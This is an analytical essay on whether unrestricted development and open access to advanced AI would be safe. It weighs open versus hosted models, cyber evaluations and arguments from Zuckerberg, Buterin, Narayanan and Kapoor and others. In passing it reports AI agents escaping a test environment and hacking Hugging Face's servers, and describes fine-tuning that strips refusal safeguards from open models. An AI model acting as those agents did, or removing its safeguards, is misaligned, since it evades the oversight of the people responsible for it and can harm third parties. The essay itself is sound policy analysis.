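# Would unrestricted development of advanced AI be safe enough to give everyone free access?

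## What unrestricted development and access would mean

An AI model is a computer program whose abilities come mostly from training. Its developer runs it on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until it does useful work. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, can write software, answer specialist questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model that finds weak points in software can help engineers repair them, but it can also help thieves break in. Governments, companies and researchers therefore disagree about who should have such models and on what terms.

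One view is that everyone should be free to build and use advanced AI because catastrophe would remain too unlikely to justify any restriction on individuals. Its supporters would let anyone train, modify and run the most capable systems without permission, testing or monitoring. Catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. An attack that shut a city's hospitals for a week would be serious and might kill people, but it would not count as a catastrophe because the city would recover.

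### A forecast and a moral judgement

The claim combines a forecast with a moral judgement, and either could be true without the other. The forecast is that the probability of catastrophe, *p*, would be low if development and access were unrestricted. The moral judgement is that neither a probability that low nor any harm smaller than a catastrophe gives anyone the right to restrict individuals.

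If *p* is one in a hundred and the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected toll is ten million deaths, many of them among people who never used an AI model. Someone could accept that forecast, consider the catastrophe unlikely, and still want limits. Smaller harms can also support limits. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), a talk by an AI safety researcher at MIT, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual images of children prefer models they can run offline, where there is little chance of moderation. That would give legislators a reason to act even if *p* were zero.

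Conversely, a person may hold that adults have a right to build and run what they like, whatever others do with the same tools. That person would see a high *p* as terrible news but not as grounds for a ban. A restriction also helps only to the extent that it lowers *p*, so a high *p* does little to justify a rule that people can easily get around.

### Hosted access

Arguments about "open AI" often conflate three freedoms: to use a model that someone else hosts, to download and alter a model, and to train one. These differ greatly in cost and in what anyone can still do when something goes wrong.

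With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers and the user sends it requests over the internet. Most people use AI this way, and it is cheap. For example, the developer plan from Featherless, which sells access to models, includes $50 of credits a month and covers Kimi K3, one of the strongest downloadable models of 2026.

The provider can monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A provider can also withdraw a model. *Open Technical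 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI returned to an earlier version.

Control of this kind restricts honest users. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, investigated a break-in on its own servers, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used downloadable models instead. Developers also decide who can use their models, and they withheld some of their 2026 models from the public.

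A company that hosts a model does not necessarily monitor how people use it, though. Featherless, one such host, advertises that it logs neither prompts nor answers. Once a model's weights are public, any number of companies can host it, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another.

### Downloading and altering open weights

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the learned parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The hardware needed ranges from a good home computer to a rack of servers.

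Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is one of the cheaper models to run. It has about 30 billion parameters and needs 24 gigabytes of video memory, according to Notebookcheck's *Meta Muse Glimmer runs offline on one GPU*; a high-end gaming card or a well-equipped Mac has that much. The model's download page, Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes it as built for autonomous tasks on consumer machines without a network connection. When it runs offline, outsiders can't monitor what it does. Muse Glimmer is well short of the frontier, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models for consumer graphics cards take a year or less to match the performance of earlier frontier models (*Open-weight models*).

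Running Kimi K3 is a much bigger undertaking. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights, about 1.56 terabytes of data, in late July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 sub-networks or "experts", and uses about 104 billion of them for each fragment of text. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded when nobody can predict which ones the next fragment will need. Featherless estimates that the model needs sixteen Nvidia H200 chips in two servers, which cost roughly $740,000 to buy or $35,000 to $50,000 a month to rent. Featherless profits if running K3 oneself looks impractical, but vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup guide for software that runs models, also recommends two H200 servers.

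K3 is easier to afford than the monthly figure suggests. At the median rental price that Featherless quotes, $4.29 per chip per hour, sixteen chips cost about $69 an hour, or about $1,650 a day. A determined individual can pay that. The rental company may know who the customer is, but not necessarily what the customer does with the machines.

Single tasks cost even less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared the price of one long attempt to break into a simulated company network. The attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which also made less progress.

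The law does little to limit use. TechInformed reports that the Kimi K3 licence permits use, modification and distribution, with conditions on large hosting businesses and on products above certain sizes, but none on internal use.

### Why safeguards come off and releases stay out

Some safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers, are separate software, and a person who runs the weights at home can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This training adjusts the weights, and anyone who downloads them can adjust them again, usually by fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on chosen examples.

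Casper said in November 2025 that the best techniques for making refusals survive hostile fine-tuning held for "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. That many steps take a tiny fraction of the work of training a model, and most people don't need to do it themselves. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that other users had already tuned to lack safeguards, and CBS News later found more than 8,000 under a single search term.

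Some open models have few safeguards to remove. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on hacking tasks in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which leaves less for fine-tuning to bring out. Casper says this makes models roughly ten times as resistant to fine-tuning for hazardous biology. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful skills overlap closely, as in attacking and defending computers.

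Recall fails for a simpler reason, which is that the developer doesn't control the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o because every copy in use ran on machines under its control. Its open model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but no one has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. AISI describes the developer's options as "lost permanently" at release. It also counts this permanence as a benefit, because a business that builds on open weights knows that no supplier can change or discontinue the model it uses.

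### Training a powerful system of one's own

Developers rarely publish what it costs to train a frontier model, but even running a large one is expensive. One working copy of Kimi K3 needs three-quarters of a million dollars of hardware. Training a model of that size takes far more machines, working together for weeks or months, as well as data and skilled engineers, so few companies and no ordinary individuals can do it.

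Access to advanced chips is an obstacle as well as money. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, postponed releases because it could not get enough of them. The US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, is a cheaper method. Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer from its own larger model. Many observers believe that Chinese laboratories have done the same with American models, but several of the laboratories deny it.

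Governments can therefore exert some control over large-scale training before it starts, by regulating the sale and rental of chips. They have much less control once a model is trained, because its developer decides whether to test it, secure it or publish it. At present, only companies and states can in practice train a frontier model, so removing restrictions would mainly let individuals use whatever those organisations choose to release.

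### How far open models trail

The effect of unrestricted development and access depends on how far the models anyone can download trail the ones companies keep private. Analysts usually measure this gap as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. The result varies with the test used. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. CAISI used its own aggregate to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

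| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | Spring 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
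| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General (Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model) | 177 days |

I see no clear trend in these numbers.

The gap AISI measured was smaller than the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later reading, on a different test, does not show further narrowing. Tom's Hardware projects that chip rules and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released in November. All these gaps are measured from the closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

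A model a few months behind the frontier can also be much less capable, because the frontier moves quickly. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

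Anyone who can pay for the hardware already has nearly unrestricted access to models some months behind the frontier, but not to frontier models. A year without major incidents involving open models is therefore evidence about older abilities, but much weaker evidence about the newest ones.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is harm that nobody intends, such as when a model gets a drug dose wrong and a tired nurse relies on it. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example, because the intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, though the damage fell far short of catastrophe. The line between an accident and a loss of control can blur, but in a loss of control the system keeps doing something its operators would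 stop if they knew about it and were able to.

The distinction matters because precautions differ in what they cover. Checking customers' identities may deter a would-be poisoner, but it does nothing about a well-meaning operator whose system goes astray. Monitoring a model and being able to switch it off help in all these cases, but developers lose both abilities when they release the weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay of February 2026, applies this to loss of control, arguing that even if a careful company controls its own systems, many other people will run open models, some with hardly any precautions. The essay describes how this could lead to catastrophe but doesn't estimate how often it would, so we can't get a value for *p* from it.

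### What defenders of open models accept

Most prominent defenders of wide access do not call for unrestricted development and access. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though according to CBS News they acknowledged "real and distinct risks". A signatory could still support tests before release or rules for very large training runs.

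Casper thinks the benefits of open models are hard to overstate, since they spread power and let outsiders do safety research. But he and his colleagues want developers to test what a model can do after tampering, and to try partial access before a full release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended wide distribution in an essay. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* describes how the company nonetheless kept its Muse Spark model proprietary for months after its April 2026 debut before offering an open version.

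The pure claim goes further than any of this, since it rules out compulsory testing, monitoring and permission even for the most capable systems. Someone could refute it without refuting the companies' letter. Many of these defenders can fairly cite a good record for the open models released so far, but that record would not be enough to establish the pure claim.

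## The case that wide distribution keeps AI safe

Some supporters of wide access argue that spreading AI widely would itself prevent catastrophe, even with systems much stronger than today's, because people equipped with AI would keep one another in check. Mark Zuckerberg gave the fullest version of this argument on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety".

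Zuckerberg's essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, which he expects people to be using within a few years. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay came days after a Meta model hacked another company. He was defending wide access when developers' control of their models was already in doubt.

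### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg argues that a single superintelligence could not be benevolent to everyone, because it would have to put some people's values above others'. "Humanity is not a monoculture," he writes, and no technical advance can align one system with everyone's opposing interests. He wants each person to have an AI agent that carries out tasks on their behalf and serves their goals within legal and safety limits.

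Many people who favour regulation could accept this much. Drivers with different destinations still want every car to pass the same brake test. But an agent that serves each user's goals would also serve a poisoner's. Safety would then depend on the "safety boundaries" that Zuckerberg mentions only briefly, or on other people being able to stop the poisoner.

Zuckerberg relies mostly on people to check one another. Those with competing interests already do so in markets, politics and social life, and they check businesses and governments as well. He expects this to continue when everyone has a superintelligent agent, and he thinks having several leading laboratories whose models have different values would add a further check.

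Some people will still try to do harm. Zuckerberg answers that police and armies in a free society have more weapons and better intelligence than criminals. With AI they would also have more computing power, so they could get more work out of the same model, and sometimes a better model.

The rest of the argument relies on equal access to produce the balance, but here safety depends on defenders having more than everyone else. Somebody has to arrange that advantage, and much of it would belong to the state, whose power over individuals Zuckerberg also wants to limit. He admits the tension and proposes that laboratories give governments early versions of new models without delaying public access.

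Finally, he argues that concentration is the greater danger. The worst course he can see is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, even for responsible reasons, because nobody else would have a system able to check theirs. If AI systems began to improve themselves, a small lead could become a very large one. On this view, restrictions make catastrophe more likely, so a government would not have to trade safety against wide access.

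### The lawyer and the cybersecurity expert

The argument relies largely on two thought experiments. In the first, Zuckerberg imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had such a lawyer, he says, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

In the second, only one person has a cybersecurity superintelligence and can break into almost any system. If everyone had one, the same ability would go into finding and fixing weaknesses, and all systems would become more secure. This has a real basis, because once a software maker fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would leave attackers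 much less to find. He cites the security record of open-source software and Hugging Face's use of open models after its break-in as present-day support.

Universal access looks much safer than a monopoly in both examples, but they leave out the options in between. A thousand competing security firms might have the tool, or everyone might get it six months after browser and operating system makers had used it to repair their products. In the cybersecurity example, that delay could well be safer than giving everyone the tool immediately.

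Giving everyone access would still leave power unequal. Zuckerberg proposes free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. If more computing power buys better legal arguments, a rich litigant would still have an advantage over a poor one. The poor litigant would be far better off than with no lawyer, which is a good reason to want the technology, but the two sides would not be as evenly matched as in the example.

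### Concentration as a danger in itself

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the development of frontier models. He argued that licensing is unnecessary if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would leave it with a few companies, others rich enough to train their own models, and thieves, who could copy a model because it is a file. Everyone else would get a restricted service. The licensing board might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

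Howard prefers to trust the majority. He writes that most people "are not Bad Guys" and would use AI to create and protect. But he compares the worst case of licensing with nearly the best case of openness, and if AI becomes very powerful, giving it to everyone is at its most dangerous. A well-meaning majority helps only if it can stop or undo the harm a minority does.

Howard also thought there was time to learn, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2043 at less than 1 per cent. Zuckerberg can't rely on the same argument, because he expects superintelligence within a few years.

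The open letter of July 2026 applies the worry about concentration to today's models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces it in full. Twenty-five companies had signed when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on X, according to Fortune (2026). By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent limits by the US government.

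The signatories argue that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If an intruder broke into one of these models, or it failed in a way outsiders could not detect, everyone who depended on it would suffer. They also argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They concede that altered versions of open models are hard to trace, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard can work for fraud, because legislators can respond to the first cases, but it would bring in protections against a catastrophe only after one had happened.

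Open weights still leave some single points of failure. If thousands of businesses build on the same popular model, they may all inherit the same flaw, and its developer cannot fix their copies for them. Having a variety of models, and leaving outsiders free to inspect them, protects against this.

Many of the signatories also profit from openness. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, a Hindustan Times editorial that sides with open models, points out that Nvidia benefits when many small developers need chips. It also points out that Anthropic's chief executive, who rejects a ban on open weights, prefers chip controls and mandatory safety testing, which favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. These commercial interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which side is right.

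Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of misuse more seriously than Howard did. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work on the most advanced systems, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system." He cites an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed it had the right to make that decision.

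He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power and talent for independent scientists to work near the frontier. He thinks this would improve safety because medicine, aviation and engineering advanced when people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. But aviation has combined open criticism with compulsory testing. Investigators publish what they learn from crashes, and manufacturers need official certification before an airliner can carry passengers.

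These arguments make a good case for having several strong developers, letting outsiders examine their work, and distrusting any company that asks to be the sole judge of its own safety. None of that requires giving everyone the strongest model. Publishing weights would not end concentration, since a laboratory can release one model and keep a better one. Zuckerberg's plan relies heavily on Meta to provide agents to billions of people, though it also includes some open models.

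### Strengthening defence before relying on it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares the fear of concentrated power but doubts that spreading power is enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) sets out "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power. He warns that where attack is easier than defence, decentralisation brings a constant risk of catastrophe and a risk that somebody will offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. Wide distribution could therefore lead to the concentration of power that its supporters fear.

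He illustrates the alternative with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Public monitoring detects a new virus early, and owners of pocket air testers download an update that lets the devices recognise it. Buildings already filter their air heavily. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to shrink the outbreak. This response doesn't depend on preventing the virus from appearing, but it does depend on people having built the testers and filters beforehand. A society that distributed powerful AI before building such defences would be much more vulnerable.

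Buterin accepts stronger measures than many supporters of open AI would. He favours legal liability for harm, placed mainly on users but also on companies that develop or deploy AI, and perhaps on the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures each week from three international bodies. The signatures would authorise all such chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own. He sees this as a temporary delay, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

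Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also put defence first, though they expect AI to change society more gradually than Zuckerberg does. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argue for resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They say restriction depends on a single barrier, which could fail if one breakthrough made training cheaper. In their view, better software repair, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and help for poorly defended institutions would reduce harm wherever an attack came from.

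Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is automated bug-finding. For years, programs called fuzzers have fed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, which exposes weaknesses at a scale no human can match. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that such transitions are painless, and they recall that in the early years of internet worms, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

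Those sites recovered, so the precedent supports optimism about damage that people can repair, but it is much less informative about mass death. In their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Their account of the likely future, even if correct, therefore doesn't establish how large *p* is.

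All of these writers want power spread more widely than a few closed laboratories would allow, but they accept different limits.

| Source | Limits accepted |
|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Early government access to unfinished models; approval of release criteria by Meta's independent directors; export controls on chips; a change of strategy on biology if harmful cases appear |
| Signatories of the July 2026 letter | Protections tied to demonstrated harms; targeted rules against unlawful copying of closed models |
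| Howard | Rules for high-risk uses; disclosure; safety checks before some connections between AI and sensitive infrastructure |
| Konwinski | Rejects openness "at all costs", but proposes a research commons and no specific restriction |
| Buterin | Liability; a temporary cut in industrial computing power in an emergency |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Voluntary testing before release, if it gives defenders time; transparency and audits; controls on dangerous materials |

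Howard comes closest to defending no restrictions on building or running even the most capable systems. He opposes controls on developing models because, he says, a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face calls the distinction between development and use into question, because the OpenAI agent behind it was meant to be in an isolated test environment, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Howard could reply that testing a model counts as using it, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory before release.

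### When equal tools produce safety

Suppose AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times more effective. *The Dual Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the world would still change, because everything would happen faster and mistakes would do more harm to weak systems. Giving both sides equal tools keeps people safe only if victims can repair the damage or respond to the attack, defenders can act in time, and protection reaches the people under attack.

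A courtroom meets these conditions by design. An appeal court can overturn a wrong verdict. Each side normally learns the other's case and has time to prepare a reply. The same judge and rules bind both sides, and many countries provide lawyers for criminal defendants who cannot pay. Better lawyers on both sides can then make the result fairer. Two feuding neighbours with equally good rifles are also evenly matched, but if one shoots first, the other may never be able to respond.

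A firm that loses customers to a rival's invention can often copy it or make something better, and a bank can restore its records and compensate a customer after a theft. Nobody can bring back the dead, so a defence that stops most attacks may be good enough against theft but far too weak against mass murder.

Free access could be unsafe even though good people outnumber bad ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten million of the world's 8.3 billion people used AI to attempt an attack that could kill millions. That would be 830 attempts, and if defenders stopped 99 per cent of them, about eight would succeed. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 per cent, defenders would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about one in 83,000, assuming that the attempts were independent. The real number of willing and able attackers may be far lower than 830, and the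 case for free access depends heavily on whether it is.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, says Zuckerberg's essay does not explain how a balance of power would handle a harm that society cannot learn from and then correct, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Defenders who would win eventually can still lose everything before then. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that frontier AI can already find software flaws faster than people can fix them. They argue that a head start for defenders is wasted unless somebody decides which flaws matter most and gets the fixes to those who need them.

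In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander is fairly relaxed about open models leading to an AI takeover, partly because closed models are about six months ahead. If their developers can make them reliable, they can warn the public and prepare. That is a sensible reason to tolerate today's open models, but the six-month lead exists only because the strongest models are not yet available for everyone to download and alter. If every laboratory published its best model as soon as it finished training, the lead would disappear.

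Zuckerberg may be right that defenders will have more computing power in total, but a defence ministry's computing power does not protect a small clinic's records system, and an attacker can choose to target the clinic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make one of the strongest optimistic cases for resilience, list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk.

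Wide access helps most in cyber defence. The developer who blogs as antirez observes that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss flaws they could otherwise find if they are outside the programmes that provide the best cyber models. Attackers who can retrain open models don't have that problem, so restricting access can leave some defenders worse off than their attackers. But access alone is not enough for a hospital, which also needs someone to run the model, judge its findings and install the repairs without interrupting patients' care.

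Defenders could do well on average across these contests and still fail. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that if hostile AI systems win in any one field that is sufficient for a takeover, success in the other fields doesn't save the defenders. The same holds for a human attacker who needs only one route to mass death. To show that free access is safe, its supporters would have to show that, on every such route, either the conditions hold or attacks are extremely rare.

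### David Wroe's objections

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied to Zuckerberg in an article that Open Forum also published as *Balance of terror*. He doubts that billions of people with superintelligent tools would settle into a stable balance, given how hard strategists worked to keep the Cold War stable with two main players. He also thinks a period of "carnage" might come before any balance. Two of his other objections concern the logic of Zuckerberg's argument.

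One objection is that Zuckerberg offers a false choice. Wroe says the alternative to access with few or no safeguards is regulation by accountable, elected governments, and that such regulation is not a monopoly. A food inspector can close a dirty restaurant without owning every kitchen in the city. Likewise, a government could require tests of the strongest models while dozens of companies kept competing to build them.

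The best reply is that rules strict enough to work might not stay modest. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to do without. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match frontier abilities within months. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open weights, then perhaps hosted access and the publication of research. Buterin adds that governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence. So elected governments could regulate everyone else and still leave dangerous power concentrated in their own hands.

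This argument is strong against a ban but weak against lighter rules. A government can require tests of a few very capable models before release without committing itself to policing every laptop, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that voluntary tests of this kind could help defenders. They also ask anyone who wants stronger intervention to say where it would stop. Wroe has not answered them, since he calls for "responsible, judicious regulation" without saying which rules he means. But his central point still holds, because showing that monopoly is dangerous does not show that all regulation leads to it.

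Wroe's other objection is that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from the balance-of-power strategy. He argues that a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use cannot be very reliable for cyberattacks either. "Exempted" is a little too strong. Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about biology because there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster, but his long-term answer is still faster science.

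A defender of Zuckerberg can also say that different fields deserve different treatment. A software company can send the same repair to millions of machines overnight, but doctors cannot treat millions of people that quickly. It would be reasonable to trust wide distribution in cybersecurity and be more careful in biology, so an exception for biology does not prove that the strategy fails elsewhere.

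Supporters who give this reply must accept that wide distribution produces safety only in fields where defence works, and they have to show which fields those are. Releasing a model's weights also releases its abilities in every field at once, so someone who downloads it for its skill with software also gets whatever dangerous biology its developer failed to filter out. As a further safeguard, Zuckerberg proposes adjusting the strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, but that would come too late for models already released.

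## The case from individual freedom

Zuckerberg and his allies defend wide access largely because they think it makes people safer, so their case would fail if it made people much less safe. The argument from individual freedom is that people are entitled to use advanced AI for much the same reasons that they are entitled to read, write and own a computer, and that they would keep this entitlement even if wide access made the world somewhat more dangerous.

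Writers make four arguments from individual freedom. Some want privacy, especially for people who oppose their governments. Some want to own the tools they depend on. Others think that restricting AI restricts thought, research and speech. Still others hold that citizens don't need permission to use a tool, so the state must justify any limit. Articles often combine several of these arguments, but a person can accept one and reject the rest.

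### A dissident planning a protest

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in using AI, argues for privacy in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*. He imagines a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, alone late at night, who has to plan a protest for the next day. She can't finish before dawn without AI.

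If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, she has to send her plan to a company's servers, and Gladstein describes several ways the police could get it from there. A government can demand it, and large AI companies comply with some demands to stay in business in a country. A rogue employee or a spy can steal it. Closed models also generally require a card from a bank the company trusts, which billions of people don't have.

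A court can force even a provider with no malicious intent to hand over users' conversations. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it over copyright, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. OpenAI could hand them over only because they were on its servers.

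A dissident who downloads a model's open weights can run it on her own laptop without going through a company. No outside server keeps a record of what she asks, and nobody can cut off her access by closing her account.

Running a model locally prevents the police from getting an activist's conversations from an AI provider. This matters because a single provider's records could expose thousands of activists at once. But Gladstein's claim that she can then work "with no fear of any information being leaked" is too strong. The police can still seize her laptop or infect it with spyware. If she lets the model search the web, her searches leave the machine, and she eventually has to tell other people where to meet.

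Gladstein also writes that no one can stop a person downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. A government that controls the internet can block the site, but people could still pass copies around on memory sticks, which is impossible with a hosted model.

He concedes that local AI is still in its early stages. Anyone can run a small model on a phone, but he thinks models of that size are too weak for the personal agents that activists need. He has seen activists use agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. His first-hand testimony doesn't measure how much AI helps, but it does show that these users need more than a chatbot.

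A laptop can run a better model than a phone can. The Atlantic Council reports that more than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 will be able to run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, about four times the size of Muse Glimmer. Few activists in Iran are likely to own one of these laptops soon. Kimi K3 is far too large for any laptop, and if the dissident rented servers to run it, she would again depend on an outside company that the police could approach. Some hosts, such as Featherless, promise not to log prompts, but she could not easily check.

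### Owning a model and renting one

People may want to own a model for reasons other than privacy. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander writes that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open. A company that offers a closed model lets people use it temporarily, on the company's terms. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks ownership could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Yeomen farmed their own land, while serfs worked a lord's land on his conditions.

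OpenAI protected its users when it withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update. The same power could let a company withdraw a model that a business had built its products around, or refuse to serve a whole line of work. The Atlantic Council also reports an argument by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the buyer of a closed model gives up business knowledge as well as money, because it has to reveal that knowledge to make the model useful. A law firm, for example, can keep its knowledge private by running its own model.

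The comparison with yeomen is a little too generous. A yeoman could live off the same field for decades, but a model soon falls behind newer ones. Its owner can fine-tune it but can't train its successor, and Alexander notes that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it". Since 2025 the best open models have come from Chinese laboratories, so an American or European owner who wants a better one usually has to wait for a foreign company to release it. Owning a model lets people keep the abilities it already gives them, which may be enough for a clinic or a newspaper.

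Alexander treats ownership as a right that other concerns can outweigh. He is neutral about open weights, expects governments to ban them after criminals do serious damage, and thinks there are other ways to avoid serfdom, though they are fewer and harder. But he thinks the benefits are large enough that supporters of open weights deserve the chance to prove him wrong.

### Inquiry, expression and computer code

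In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Daniel Jeffries fears that filtered models repeating official opinion will replace the open web, where anyone can publish without an intermediary. He argues that people should be free to share research openly and to interact with AI as they like. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, likewise argues that whether scientists develop language models openly or in secret has crucial implications for intellectual freedom and democracy.

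Someone who wants to explore an unpopular idea can try several hosted models, much as a reader can try several publishers, and has a serious complaint only if they all refuse. But a scientist who wants to know why a model deceives people may need to examine its internal workings, which providers of closed models rarely allow.

Jeffries adds that free societies are built on risk. People drive although they might die in a crash, and nobody bans kitchen knives because of a stabbing. He praises societies that let people "take on risk for themselves", a phrase that leaves open whether the same freedom covers risks to others.

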